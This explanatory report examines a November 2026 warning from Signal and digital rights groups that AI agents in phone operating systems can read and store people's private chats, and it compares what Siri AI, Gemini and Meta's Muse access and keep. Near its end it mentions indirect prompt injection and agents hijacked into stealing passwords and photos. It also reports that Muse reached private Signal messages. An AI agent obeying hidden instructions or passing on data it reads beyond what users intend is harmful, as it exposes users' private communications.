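# Privacy advocates' November 2026 warning about AI agents on phones

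## What Politico reported and who gave the warning

In November 2026 the news organisation Politico reported a warning from privacy advocates about AI agents on phones. An AI agent is AI software that can read information and operate apps to carry out tasks for a user, as well as answer questions. Apple and Google now build such agents into their phone operating systems. According to the report, the agents collect people's messages, photos and emails on a scale that makes the Snowden revelations look like a joke. Those revelations, which began in June 2013, exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its partners through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency.

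The story began on Friday 20 November 2026, when Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging organisation Signal, announced in a post on its blog, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026), that its app would start blocking phone agents from capturing chats off the screen. Politico's report followed within days, and versions in other languages were out by Tuesday 24 November. Laranjeira (2026), in *Mensagens, fotografias e emails*, reported in Portuguese that the warning came from Signal's leaders. About a quarter of an hour later, Skai.gr published *AI Agents στα κινητά τηλέφωνα* (2026) in Greek, which included remarks from two named speakers and reported that three companies had declined to comment.

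Most of the warning comes from Signal. One of the two speakers works there, and the technical claims are Signal's too.

### Signal, encryption and the operating system

Signal is a free app for messages and calls, run by the nonprofit Signal Foundation. It is popular with journalists, activists and, occasionally, government officials who want to avoid scrutiny, according to a Bloomberg report, The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026). The programmer Moxie Marlinspike developed it as a more secure alternative to services such as WhatsApp. It collects little metadata (records of who wrote to whom and when). In March 2025, the app made headlines because White House officials had used it to plan a military operation. It was not intended for that purpose, but security professionals rank it among the most secure messaging apps in the world, according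 to an AFP explainer from that month, Space War's *What is Signal and is it secure?* (2025). WhatsApp and Google Messages also use its encryption method, the Signal Protocol, according to CyberInsider's *Signal President Warns AI Agents Are Making Encryption Irrelevant*. A threat to encrypted chats on a phone is therefore unlikely to affect only Signal's users.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that it can be read only on the sender's and recipient's devices, called the endpoints. The sender's phone encrypts the message before sending it, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. Signal's servers relay the encrypted text but don't hold the key, so anyone who seized them would find no readable messages. The encryption doesn't protect a message once it is displayed on an endpoint.

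The operating system is the software that runs a device and controls what appears on its screen and what every app can do. iPhones run Apple's iOS, most other phones run Google's Android, and computers run Microsoft's Windows or Apple's macOS. An app like Signal relies on the operating system to display its text, show notifications, store files and connect to the network. Whittaker calls the three companies' systems "the oceans in which Signal, and other applications, must swim". Even a well-written app depends entirely on what the operating system does with its output.

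A phone agent is an AI agent built into the operating system. Apple's is Siri AI, which has a feature called Onscreen Awareness, and Google's is Gemini Intelligence. Bologa (2026) observes in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* that an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply to rearrange a meeting. According to Whittaker, an agent in the operating system gets such information by scanning the screen, including any Signal chat that is open at the time.

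Muse, an agent from Facebook's owner Meta, runs on phones but comes from outside the operating system and works through permissions that the user grants during setup. That makes it a third-party agent rather than a phone agent in the sense used here. Whittaker treats it as a separate problem that needs its own tools.

The word "collect" in the warning can cover at least four things. Access means an agent can read data, and collection means it does read the data. Retention means the agent or its maker stores what it has read, and disclosure means somebody passes the data on to another company or a government. An agent might have access to every chat on a phone and never open one, or it might read a single message to answer a question and keep nothing, so evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next.

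### Who made which claim

The opening sentence of the Greek version on Skai.gr attributes the Snowden comparison to privacy advocates in general, but the only person named as making it is Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's head of strategy and global affairs. Tiwari told Politico, in paraphrase, that the ability of billions of devices to spy constantly on their users makes the Snowden revelations look like a joke. His claim is more careful than the opening sentence because it concerns the access devices have, while the opening describes agents already on people's phones and collecting information. Skai.gr doesn't attribute the list of messages, photos and emails to any speaker, and Whittaker's blog post is about Signal messages.

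The story's first paragraph presents what agents could do as something they are already doing. A reader who stopped there would come away with that stronger claim and the impression that several people supported it. The change may just be the usual compression at the top of a news story.

Tiwari also warned that governments could ask technology companies for the data that agents gather. The two main ways for a state to read an end-to-end encrypted conversation today are to break the encryption or to get malicious software onto one of the phones, and both are difficult. If an agent's maker held a copy of what the agent had read, the state might be able to get the conversation through a legal demand to that company instead. This is usually called compelled access, a government's use of legal powers to make a company hand over data it holds or can obtain. Tiwari presented this as a possibility,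 and it depends on the company having stored the data or being able to get it.

The main technical claim in the warning is that Google, Apple and Microsoft are placing agents so deep in their operating systems that the agents can get around the privacy protections of individual apps. Skai.gr attributes this claim to Signal's makers, and Whittaker makes the full argument in her post. She first describes the collection and storage of data as a risk, then as a fact. At the start she writes that Signal is restricting agents from "potentially capturing and storing" users' data. A few paragraphs later, she writes that the same data "is being captured, stored, and made accessible", and that it may end up in a database on the device or on a distant server, depending on which of them the agent is using. This leaves open whether the data stay on the phone, which matters greatly to the user.

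Whittaker also admits that there is much Signal does not know. Its developers have spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS, trying to work out what happens when these AI systems access an app's data, and she complains of "a significant lack of documentation". Signal has examined the actual systems, which few other critics can claim, and its alarm is at least partly about being unable to find out what the agents do. Because it is still trying to establish this, it cannot yet say how much data they collect.

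The second speaker named in the Politico report is Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the European Digital Rights network (EDRi). She asked for strict limits on what AI agents may access. She worries that the companies that control operating systems could soon decide, in effect, how much privacy people are entitled to, even people who have deliberately chosen services designed to protect it. Her argument is about who gets to decide, so it doesn't depend on how much data anyone has collected so far or how well phone agents behave this year.

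Whittaker makes nearly the same point about confidential computing, a technique in which servers process data inside sealed hardware so that even their operator should be unable to see it. She calls it an incomplete solution, partly because providers still decide how far any privacy guarantee extends. This shared point is probably the most durable part of the warning, and the part that sounds least like Snowden.

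Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's claims, so the story did not include their account of what their agents read and keep. Large companies decline to comment on accurate and inaccurate reports alike, so the refusal is not evidence either way. Whittaker does write that Google and Apple are "engaging" with Signal on how their systems should treat privacy-sensitive apps, and that she is cautiously optimistic about it. She does not name Microsoft there. Microsoft no longer makes a phone operating system, but it is part of the dispute because of what it did on Windows in 2025.

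### What each side has at stake

Signal is a nonprofit, but it has a stake in the issue. It promises users that only the people in a conversation can read it. If the operating system can also read it, Signal can no longer guarantee that by itself, however good its code is. Whittaker herself describes the agents as "an existential threat to Signal". An organisation that believes its existence is at risk has strong reason both to describe the danger vividly and to investigate it properly.

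Whittaker makes two demands of the companies Signal criticises. The first is an opt-out that would let developers tell the operating system to keep AI agents out of their apps. It would have to cover screen reading, files, notifications and any other route to the app's data, while leaving the app fully usable. The second is proper documentation of how agents access and process data. Both would help Signal and other developers whose apps hold sensitive data, such as banks. But a developer opt-out would take the choice away from users who want an agent to read their chats aloud or summarise them, unless the developer lets them decide.

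EDRi, a Brussels-based network of European digital rights groups, lobbies the EU institutions on privacy law. It sells nothing that competes with Siri or Gemini. Its interest is in regulation, so a call for strict limits is unsurprising. Domínguez de Olazábal's view is presumably sincere and well informed, but it adds no independent evidence about how the agents work.

The companies have the most money at stake. An assistant that can act across all of a user's apps gives people a reason to buy a phone and stay with its maker, and an assistant that can't access messages and email is much less useful. The stakes rose further on 16 July 2026, when the European Commission decided under the EU's Digital Markets Act that Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own AI services can use. Bologa counts eleven features in the decision. More companies may soon be reading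 what is on people's phones, with the users' consent, and the owners of the operating systems would rather keep that access to themselves.

That has led Apple to make some of the same arguments as the privacy advocates. In a filing to the Commission on the measures it had proposed for Android, Apple listed the risks of AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The list begins with data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a device, and includes indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or message that the agent will read. Apple was objecting to a rule that would open an operating system to other companies' AI, and said applying the same measures to iOS would be incompatible with its approach to product design. Apple's own agents would not obviously avoid the risks it listed.

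George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, whom Bologa cites, argues that companies such as Apple and Google have a commercial interest in making openness look dangerous. Bologa agrees but adds that this interest does not show whether a protection is real, so regulators have to test the companies' objections and be ready to find them right or wrong. It makes sense to treat Signal the same way.

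### A warning with a history

In Germany, Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, introduced the November announcement with the words "Einmal mehr" ("once more"). In 2025, Signal had by default blocked Recall from capturing its chats. Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes screenshots of the user's activity and stores them so that the user can search them later. Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, presents the new block on phones as a repeat of that step.

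By the end of that year, the argument had grown from a complaint about one Windows feature into a broader one about AI agents in operating systems. In an interview for Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), published on 27 November, Whittaker said that companies were building agents into operating systems in ways that were "very reckless and insensitive to cybersecurity and privacy basics". She said the danger extended beyond Signal to anyone who wants to develop apps safely on top of an operating system. The phrase "existential threat", which ran through the coverage in November 2026, was already a year old. As Meta was adding AI features to WhatsApp and Messenger, she also remarked that nobody wants AI in their messaging app, a judgement about taste and competitors that doesn't bear on whether the architecture is dangerous.

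In December 2025, Tiwari and Whittaker gave the fullest early version of the warning in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual gathering of hackers in Germany. They argued that agents change what an operating system is. It used to be a fairly neutral manager of resources, dividing memory and screen space among apps. With an agent inside, it becomes "an active, goal-oriented infrastructure", and the company that develops it, not users or app makers, ultimately controls it. One of their examples was Recall, a "photographic memory" of everything the user does.

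LeVasseur (2026), an enthusiastic commentator at the research group Internet Safety Labs, drew out two steps in the reasoning. First, a monitoring function can capture more the lower it sits in a device, and at the hardware level it covers everything that every user of the machine does. Second, the makers of an assistant meant to help with any task cannot predict which information it will need, so they have a standing reason to give it everything. Together, these steps explain why Signal worries more about an agent in the operating system than about a chatbot in its own app. They establish that broad access is likely, but not whether the makers will choose to limit what the agent reads and stores.

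In a recorded talk with Tiwari, transcribed on the site Learning Library, Whittaker says that she, Tiwari and a senior technologist at Signal had been tracking agents in operating systems for over a year. She acknowledges that these agents are not the only danger from agentic AI, and describes the available remedies as a way to "stem the bleeding in the short term". Her remarks suggest that Signal does not see a screenshot block as its answer to the whole problem, though its opponents or admirers may treat it as one.

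In January 2026, The Star reported Whittaker's description of agents as "perilous" for secure apps. It also cited the consultancy McKinsey's point that agents are a security risk because they are meant to operate with little human oversight. According to CyberInsider, Whittaker explained that an agent coordinating an event for its user needs the calendar, the browser, a means of payment and a messaging app such as Signal. To reach them all, it needs something close to root access, the highest level of control over a device. She called this "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system, after the layer of cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. By June she was using harsher language, calling agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data, as reported in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin,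 2026). In security, a backdoor usually means a way in that someone has deliberately built to bypass protections. An agent that the user can see and partly control is different, though its effect on a private chat may be similar.

Other groups had taken up the cause in the meantime. On 12 March 2026 Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital rights organisation, launched a letter campaign about the danger that agents pose to Signal groups, giving the example of ICE Watch (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency). It went further than Tiwari later did, claiming that most agentic AI systems are designed to read and save everything that appears on the user's screen, private or not. The campaign's letter, *AI SNITCHES*, is addressed to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, twice as many companies as Signal usually names. Government demands for data appear near the top,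 where the group complains that the US government is scraping and subpoenaing everything from social media to driving habits. The campaign raised this concern about the US government in particular eight months before Tiwari made a similar point about governments to Politico.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, ran its own campaign in 2026 called Encrypt It Already. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed Signal's update as "a useful new barrier" against a problem the foundation had been highlighting all year. In her post, Whittaker thanks allies who had pushed for similar changes and links to the foundation's October announcement that users could now exclude apps from Siri AI. Because these organisations cite each other, the warnings from "privacy advocates" may not all rest on independent examination of the agents. So far, only Signal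 describes having examined them itself.

### What was new in November

AI agents were now on phones. When Signal blocked Recall in 2025, it was responding to a feature on Windows computers, and much of what Whittaker said over the following year was about where the industry was heading. Apple announced in September 2026 that Siri AI had arrived. In her post, Whittaker names two features, Apple's Onscreen Awareness and Google's Gemini Intelligence. People carry their phones everywhere and have most of their private conversations on them, so the earlier argument now applied to far more of their lives.

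Signal also added a block against AI assistants that try to read the screen. It is on by default in iOS 27 and on Android devices where the app can detect such an attempt. Signal concedes that the block has gaps, which Gil (2026) also reported the same day in *Signal Is Fighting to Keep AI Agents Out of Your Private Messages*. Changing the app's default behavior was a stronger statement than another interview would have been, and it gave reporters an event to write about.

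New evidence from outside Signal came on the morning of 20 November, when the Spanish site MovilZona relayed a Reuters investigation into Meta's agent, Muse. *La IA de Meta puede acceder a tus mensajes* (2026) reports that Muse had gained access to private Signal messages on Android and on a Mac without breaking the encryption. This observed case is good evidence that an agent can read Signal chats at the endpoint, as Whittaker had been describing since 2025. But Muse is a third-party agent and reaches the screen through permissions that users are encouraged to grant. Whittaker writes that in many cases such agents exploit accessibility settings, which exist to help people with disabilities use their phones. The finding does not show what data is collected by Siri AI or Gemini Intelligence, the agents the Politico report was about.

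## What phone agents read, keep and send

The most detailed evidence on what phone agents do with data comes from Apple, which has published a long description of Siri AI, a set of privacy terms and a separate policy for users who agree to share their conversations. Most of the useful detail about Gemini Intelligence, and even more of it about Muse, comes from digital rights groups and reporters who have worked through the settings. Privacy terms are only a company's promises about how it will handle data, but Apple's are specific enough to show where the warning is overstated, and in a few places they support it.

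### What Siri AI can reach

When Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI in June, it advertised access to nearly the same data that the Politico story lists. The company wrote that the assistant can bring up relevant information from a user's messages, emails and photos, such as a restaurant that a friend recommended in a text, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, or pictures from a recent trip. There is therefore little dispute about access, which Apple advertises as the point of the product and the advocates describe as a danger. After the launch event, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted that Apple had walled off such data for years.

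Siri AI finds this material either in an index or on the screen, and the difference matters a lot for an app like Signal.

The index belongs to Spotlight, the search tool on Apple's devices. MacRumors gives "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?" as a sample question for the new Siri. To answer that in a second or two, the phone must almost certainly have collected information from the user's calendar and messages and kept it in searchable form before the user asked. Apple states, though, that the index works entirely on the device, and that other companies' apps feed into Siri's personal context only when their developers integrate them with Spotlight. If so, Signal can stay out of the index by contributing nothing to it.

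Siri's index of personal data keeps growing. In early October, Bonifacic's *Siri can index more of your personal data* (2026) explained how to limit it. Later that month, Apple's iOS 27.2 update added photos attached in Messages, calendar event attendees, voicemails, and Safari's browsing history and reading list, according to the anoni.net community's summary of Apple's release notes, *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Siri AI can now also recall its past conversations with the user.

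Onscreen Awareness works on what the screen shows, including chats in apps whose developers have chosen not to work with Siri. According to Apple, the user says "Hey Siri", presses the side button or swipes down from the top of the screen, and then asks about what is there. In Apple's example, someone who gets a text about a potluck asks Siri for ideas about what to bring and adds a recipe to the Notes app. Nothing in that description suggests that Siri AI watches the screen between requests. Whittaker calls the problem similar to Microsoft's Recall. The exposed content is similar, but Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds whether or not the user asks for anything, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*.

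A "request" can also be an ordinary search, however. Klosowski (2026) points out in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that iOS 27 combines Siri with Spotlight. Pulling down on the screen used to open a search for an app or a contact, and now it also invokes Siri. Someone looking up a phone number this way may not think of it as consulting an AI system.

Some of Apple's features run without a request. Siri proofreads text as the user types, in Apple's own apps and most third-party ones. A model on the phone reads incoming notifications to rank them by priority. When Siri drafts a message, it can imitate how the user normally writes to that person, including the punctuation, which almost certainly requires access to earlier messages.

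Of these, proofreading deserves more attention than it has had. It covers words the user has typed but not sent, and may never send, which in some ways are more intimate than a screenshot of a finished chat. It probably runs on the phone. This is an inference from Apple's support page, which includes a note about usage limits for several features that depend on servers, such as advanced photo editing, but not for proofreading.

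### Where Apple processes a request and what it keeps

According to Apple's privacy terms of 14 September 2026, many AI tasks run entirely on the phone. When a task needs more computing power than the phone has, the software may send the request to Apple's AI servers, called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that these servers use the data only to fulfil the request and keep nothing after returning the result, and that the company itself cannot access the contents. It may collect a few facts about the request, such as its approximate size, the features it used and how long it took, but it doesn't link them to the user's account.

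Neither these terms nor the June release indicates how often requests leave the phone, but it can't be rare. Apple's support page lists Siri AI among the features that have daily limits because they rely on server-side models, and the company plans to sell expanded access later.

Users can't tell which route a request takes when they make it because, as anoni.net notes, nothing on the screen shows it. Afterwards, those who have turned on a log called the Apple Intelligence Report can export a file of the requests that went to Private Cloud Compute, but they can't rule out the servers in advance. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, somebody asked whether an organisation could allow Apple's AI features only if everything stayed on the device. An Apple product manager answered that the company provides no such limit, though administrators can manage or turn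 off individual features. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants Apple to add one, and Samsung has offered something similar for its own phone AI.

Siri AI also relies on servers that Apple doesn't own. *Apple’s Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog the day after the June announcement, expected Siri AI to run on some combination of Google's Gemini models, Google's Confidential Inference (its version of confidential computing) and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The post called the move "good and inevitable" in most ways, but noted that these systems would handle private data from people's devices as well as their questions. According to Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first*, Apple's cloud AI now runs on Nvidia chips inside Google's cloud, where Apple's rules prevent storage and Nvidia's hardware prevents unauthorised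 access. Text that Siri AI reads off an iPhone may therefore pass through a Google data centre, though Google learns nothing from it if the protections work. Those protections now depend on the engineering of three companies, up from mainly one a year ago.

Apple's promise not to store anything covers Private Cloud Compute, but conversations with Siri are also stored elsewhere, most obviously in Siri's own history. Users can return to past conversations in the Siri AI app, and Apple syncs the history across their devices through iCloud, its online storage service. Apple calls the syncing private, but the June release doesn't specify the encryption. In Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, a reviewer who tried the test version was surprised to find a chronological archive of late-night curiosities and half-formed thoughts. Users can set an expiry date for the history.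 Before the launch, eMarketer's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage*, citing Bloomberg, gave the choices as 30 days, one year or never.

Apple keeps much more when a user opts in to a programme for improving Siri. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, a policy dated 26 October 2026, the company may store everything the user says and types to Siri, along with Siri's replies, for up to two years, and may use the transcripts to fine-tune its models. Reviewers grade a small share of the conversations and can sometimes see relevant context, such as the names of contacts or installed apps. Apple may keep the graded conversations for longer. It uses a random identifier that changes several times an hour in place of the user's name. The policy doesn't mention screen contents, so it is unclear whether Apple would store the text of a chat that Siri had read,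 but the company could store a reply from Siri that repeated part of the chat.

Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 11 February 2026, the company stored transcripts of users' requests for up to two years by default and might train models on them, even if the user had not opted in to anything. That policy came seven months before Siri AI was released, so it can't be quoted as the rule for the new assistant. But it does suggest reading the phrase "not stored" carefully. Apple uses the phrase for particular data on particular servers, and a promise about Private Cloud Compute does not necessarily cover every record that Siri generates.

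Since the iOS 27.2 update, users can keep Siri AI out of chosen apps by adding them to a list called Excluded Apps. Siri AI can't access the contents of a listed app, and Onscreen Awareness stops working there. In the first weeks after the September launch, blocking Siri from an app took several separate switches, and neither users nor developers could block Onscreen Awareness for a single app. The EFF had campaigned for the list, and Klosowski (2026) welcomed it in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Excluding an app also removes some features. If a user excludes Messages, for instance, Siri AI can no longer read out or answer texts. Users who don't want Siri AI at all can go back to the older assistant, Siri Classic, at least for now.

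The warning applies less widely than the coverage suggested, because Siri AI is limited by language, device and region. Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI launches in English this month, will add five languages* that it launched in English only. The October update brought it to six languages. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and it is not available in mainland China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In a release about the EU, Apple (2026) blames regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act, under which it says it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data. So Greek and Portuguese readers of the November story were learning about an assistant that Apple offers on Macs in their countries but not yet on iPhones.

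### What Gemini reads on Android

Google's Gemini is further along in operating other companies' apps. It can already order food and book rides through third-party Android apps, according to Keverenge's *Signal is blocking screenshots* (2026), and on 19 November Google began rolling out similar abilities on Macs. Gemini can access personal data through connected apps, notifications and the screen.

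Connected apps are the least troubling of these. Gemini reads an app's content directly only if the user has connected that app, and the user can disconnect it in Gemini's settings. Signal doesn't support the feature, so Gemini can't read Signal messages directly.

Notifications are harder to keep from Gemini. A setting called Device Assistance lets it read them, and they often contain the text of messages. The same setting controls basic functions such as timers, so the EFF, whose findings anoni.net summarises, thinks most people already have it on. These people have formally consented, but someone who just wanted a timer has probably not considered whether Google's assistant should read the first lines of their private messages.

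Google's feature for reading the screen is called screen context. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), a later article by the anoni.net community, describes it as automatic and available only in English. By late November it had two switches, one for text from the screen and one for screenshots. Both apply to the whole phone, so a user can't allow the feature in a recipe app and forbid it in a messenger. Turning them off doesn't disable "Ask about…", a separate command that lets the user deliberately show Gemini the screen.

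How much Gemini reads depends on what "automatic" means. Gemini might read the screen each time the user opens it, without a further tap, or it might read continuously. Anoni.net doesn't make clear which it does. Signal's Android app reacts when an assistant requests access to the screen, which weakly suggests separate attempts that an app can detect rather than a constant stream. Reading the screen only when the user opens Gemini would be a more convenient version of what Siri AI does, while continuous reading would be much closer to the surveillance that the advocates describe.

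Google's default storage rules look looser than Apple's in the EFF's account. An undated EFF guide, apparently written before Siri AI existed, describes a record called Gemini Apps Activity. By default, it keeps everything a user does in Gemini indefinitely, human reviewers may look at it, and Google trains its products on it. Users could turn the record off, but Google still kept their interactions for 72 hours. Google said it neither reviewed them nor used them for training during that time. The EFF objected that this appeared to be a policy choice, with no technical barrier to enforce it. The figures may well have changed since. EMarketer reports that users can set their activity to be deleted automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months.

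The guide covers what people ask Gemini to do. It doesn't show that text read automatically from the screen is saved in the same record. Whether it is saved there is the most important thing to find out about Gemini. If it is, Google is keeping parts of private chats on its own servers by default, and the warning is largely right about Android.

### Muse and its permissions

The accessibility permissions are the most important ones that users grant to Meta's Muse. They let an app read anything on the screen and press buttons for the user, as a screen reader for blind people must. Whittaker compares an agent's use of them to a skeleton key, which is fair in terms of how much the agent can access.

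The Reuters investigation established that reach, but not what Meta does with the messages afterwards. TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026) reports Meta's assurance that Muse is "private, safe and secure by design", which is too general to test. Critics quoted in the same article worry that companies could reuse data gathered by agents for AI training or targeted advertising. That concern is reasonable given Meta's business, but it is unconfirmed.

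Muse has launched in the United Kingdom, where the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority, warned in October that AI agents "may amplify and accelerate risks" to consumers. In November the office announced that Meta had committed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting, so that the office can keep watching Muse. The scheme is neither a finding against Meta nor a clearance, but through it somebody outside the company may eventually learn how Muse handles data. The office is also writing guidance on how privacy law applies to agents.

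### The three agents side by side

The Apple column in the table is based on Apple's own documents and summaries of them, and "undocumented" means that its release and privacy policies don't cover the point. The Google and Meta columns are based mostly on descriptions by the EFF, anoni.net and reporters. In those columns, "not reported" means that these sources don't cover the point, though the company may well have published an answer.

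| | Siri AI | Gemini | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a reading | Screen: a request. Index, notification ranking, proofreading: automatic | Screen context: automatic while on. "Ask about…": a request | Permissions from setup; the trigger for each reading is not reported |
| What it reaches | Screen, notifications, messages, mail, photos, calendar, voicemail, browsing history, other apps that join Spotlight | Screen, notifications, connected apps | Screen, through accessibility permissions, including Signal chats |
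| Where processing happens | On the phone or in Private Cloud Compute. Undocumented: how often each | Not reported | Not reported |
| How long data stays | Cloud: no longer than the request. Siri history: as the user sets it. With opt-in: up to two years, or more after review. Undocumented: whether opt-in storage includes screen contents | Requests: indefinitely by default in the EFF's older account, with optional deletion. Screen readings: not reported | Not reported |
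| Training of models | With opt-in, yes. Undocumented for Siri AI transcripts without it | Requests: yes by default in the EFF's older account. Screen readings: not reported | Not reported |
| How to switch it off | Excluded Apps, for each app; Siri Classic | Screen context and Device Assistance, for the whole phone only | Withdraw the permissions |
| Where it is available | iPhone 15 Pro and later, six languages; not on iPhones or iPads in the EU; not in mainland China | Screen context in English only; no Gemini app in mainland China | United Kingdom; other countries not reported |

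### One message about an appointment

Suppose a woman gets a Signal message on her iPhone from her sister, saying "the clinic has moved your biopsy to Tuesday at 10.30". Signal's new block would by default stop Siri AI from reading the chat, so suppose she has turned the block off, perhaps because she likes to take screenshots.

Her phone decrypts the message, and Signal stores a copy there, the one copy the sisters would expect. If she allows previews, the text also appears in a notification, which the operating system handles. Apple's model for ranking notifications may then read it. The model runs on the phone, and nothing leaves the device.

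She opens the chat. Going by Apple's description, Siri AI hasn't read anything on the screen yet. Then she holds the side button and says, "Add this to my calendar."

When a user asks her phone to add an event from her sister's message to her calendar, Onscreen Awareness reads what is on the screen. That may include nearby messages about their mother or about money, and Apple's documents don't specify whether the software passes on the whole screen or only the part it needs. If the model on the phone can handle the request, the copy of this material stays on the phone. Otherwise the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, which may mean a machine in one of Google's data centres. Apple promises to keep the copy there only as long as the request lasts. Apple does keep a few facts, such as the size of the request and the time it took. The user sees the same new calendar entry wherever the request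 was handled.

That entry is a lasting copy that she asked for. It is also where Signal has the least control over the message. Many people sync their calendars to an online account, and some share them with a partner or an employer. Siri AI's index also covers the calendar, so the appointment is now in the index under another app's name, even though Signal had kept it out by not taking part in Spotlight. The entry stays even if she adds Signal to her Excluded Apps the next day.

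Her Siri history may hold another copy. Her request reveals little, since "this" could be anything, but the reply might reveal more if Siri confirms that it has added a biopsy on Tuesday. Apple syncs the exchange to her other devices and keeps it until she deletes it or the period she chose ends. If she once opted in to improving Siri, Apple may also keep the exchange for up to two years without her name on it, and a reviewer might read it. If she has turned on the Apple Intelligence Report to monitor this, that log also contains a record of the request.

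If her sister had set the chat to delete messages after a day, Signal would remove its copies from both phones, but the calendar entry and the history would remain.

On an Android phone with Device Assistance on, Gemini can read the notification before she opens the chat. With screen context on, it can also read the chat without her pointing to it. Her request then goes into Gemini Apps Activity. If the EFF's older account still holds, Google keeps the request there by default, may show it to a reviewer and may train on it. An entry in Google Calendar is stored on Google's servers in any case, as calendar entries have been for many years.

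Only some of these copies come from AI. The calendar would hold the same entry if she had typed the appointment in by hand. The agent also captures the surrounding chat, may send data to a server without her being able to see it happen, and creates a record of the exchange.

### Signal's account and the companies' safeguards

Apple's documents support Whittaker's claim that captured data can end up either on the phone or on a remote server. They confirm that Siri AI has a local index and a local history, that it also uses remote servers, and that the user does not choose between the two.

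Whittaker's word "stored" is less accurate. It is right for the history on the phone, and for the index there where apps take part in it. But it contradicts Apple's terms for Private Cloud Compute, under which the servers keep nothing once they have answered. Whittaker presents no result from Signal's forensic work that would show Apple breaking that promise. Apple's position is also stronger than an ordinary privacy policy, because it invites outside experts to verify the system and a false claim would risk exposure. The evidence so far favours Apple's claim that its servers do not keep what Siri AI reads.

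Her objection to confidential computing, that the providers still set its limits, is a better argument. An inspection can establish what the servers do with a message today, but it can't bind Apple to the same design next year or give users a way to keep the message on the phone. The reply on Apple's developer forum supports her on this. Klosowski acknowledges the protections engineers have built into such systems but objects that the content of secure messaging apps may leave a device without the user's knowledge. Neither objection depends on Apple having misused anything.

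It is harder to give Google's safeguards the same credit. Google evidently has the technology, since Siri AI is supposed to run partly on its Confidential Inference. But sealing off its servers for Apple's customers doesn't show that Google does the same when its own assistant reads a screen. The storage rules that the EFF described, which include human review and training by default, also differ in kind from a promise to keep nothing.

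The warning describes agents harvesting messages, photos and emails, which implies that the data ends up with someone else. Siri AI automatically indexes a lot of data, but most of what it gathers stays on the user's phone or in an account that belongs to the user. The documents don't support the idea that Apple receives this data, except from people who have opted in and possibly in transcripts of the kind the older Siri kept. The warning fits Gemini better, because Google has by default kept what people ask its assistant. It is unclear whether Google also keeps what the assistant reads from their screens. There is good evidence that Muse has access to private chats, but hardly any about what it keeps or sends.

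Signal would argue that an agent's access to messages is itself a harm, even if no company stores a single chat. In a 2025 interview with Fortune, Whittaker called an agent's access to Signal messages "an attack vector" that nullifies the app's reason for being. An agent that can read everything gives criminals a new target, and even the best privacy terms govern only what the agent's maker does with that access.

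There is little evidence of disclosure, the last of the four steps. None of the accounts of Siri AI, Gemini or Muse documents a case in which the maker passed on a private chat that its agent had read. Apple says it won't sell the data it stores about Siri requests or use it to build marketing profiles. Data can also leak against the maker's wishes, because hidden instructions can trick an agent into passing on what it has read. FeedBagel's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU for iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* repeats the point that security researchers have already shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

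## What this means for encrypted chats and the people in them

A phone agent can read a Signal chat without breaking Signal's encryption. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to show it, and the operating system controls what the phone shows, so an agent inside the operating system can read messages that Signal's own servers cannot. An agent on the sender's phone can likewise read the text before the app encrypts it. According to Constantin's summary of Whittaker's argument, encryption no longer matters for privacy if an agent reads messages at either point.

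On 28 October 2026, Whittaker warned of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer", as quoted in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*. She doesn't claim that the mathematics of encryption has failed.

It is hard to dispute that an agent in this position can read the chat. Whether this defeats the purpose of encryption depends on what one expects encryption to guarantee. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green takes the narrow view that encryption delivers a message securely but doesn't cover what the recipient or the recipient's phone does with it afterwards. He separates this technical guarantee from the broader promises companies make to users. If a phone delivered a message with perfect encryption and then uploaded the readable text to a different server, the guarantee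 would hold, but a company that had promised it couldn't read people's messages might have broken its promise.

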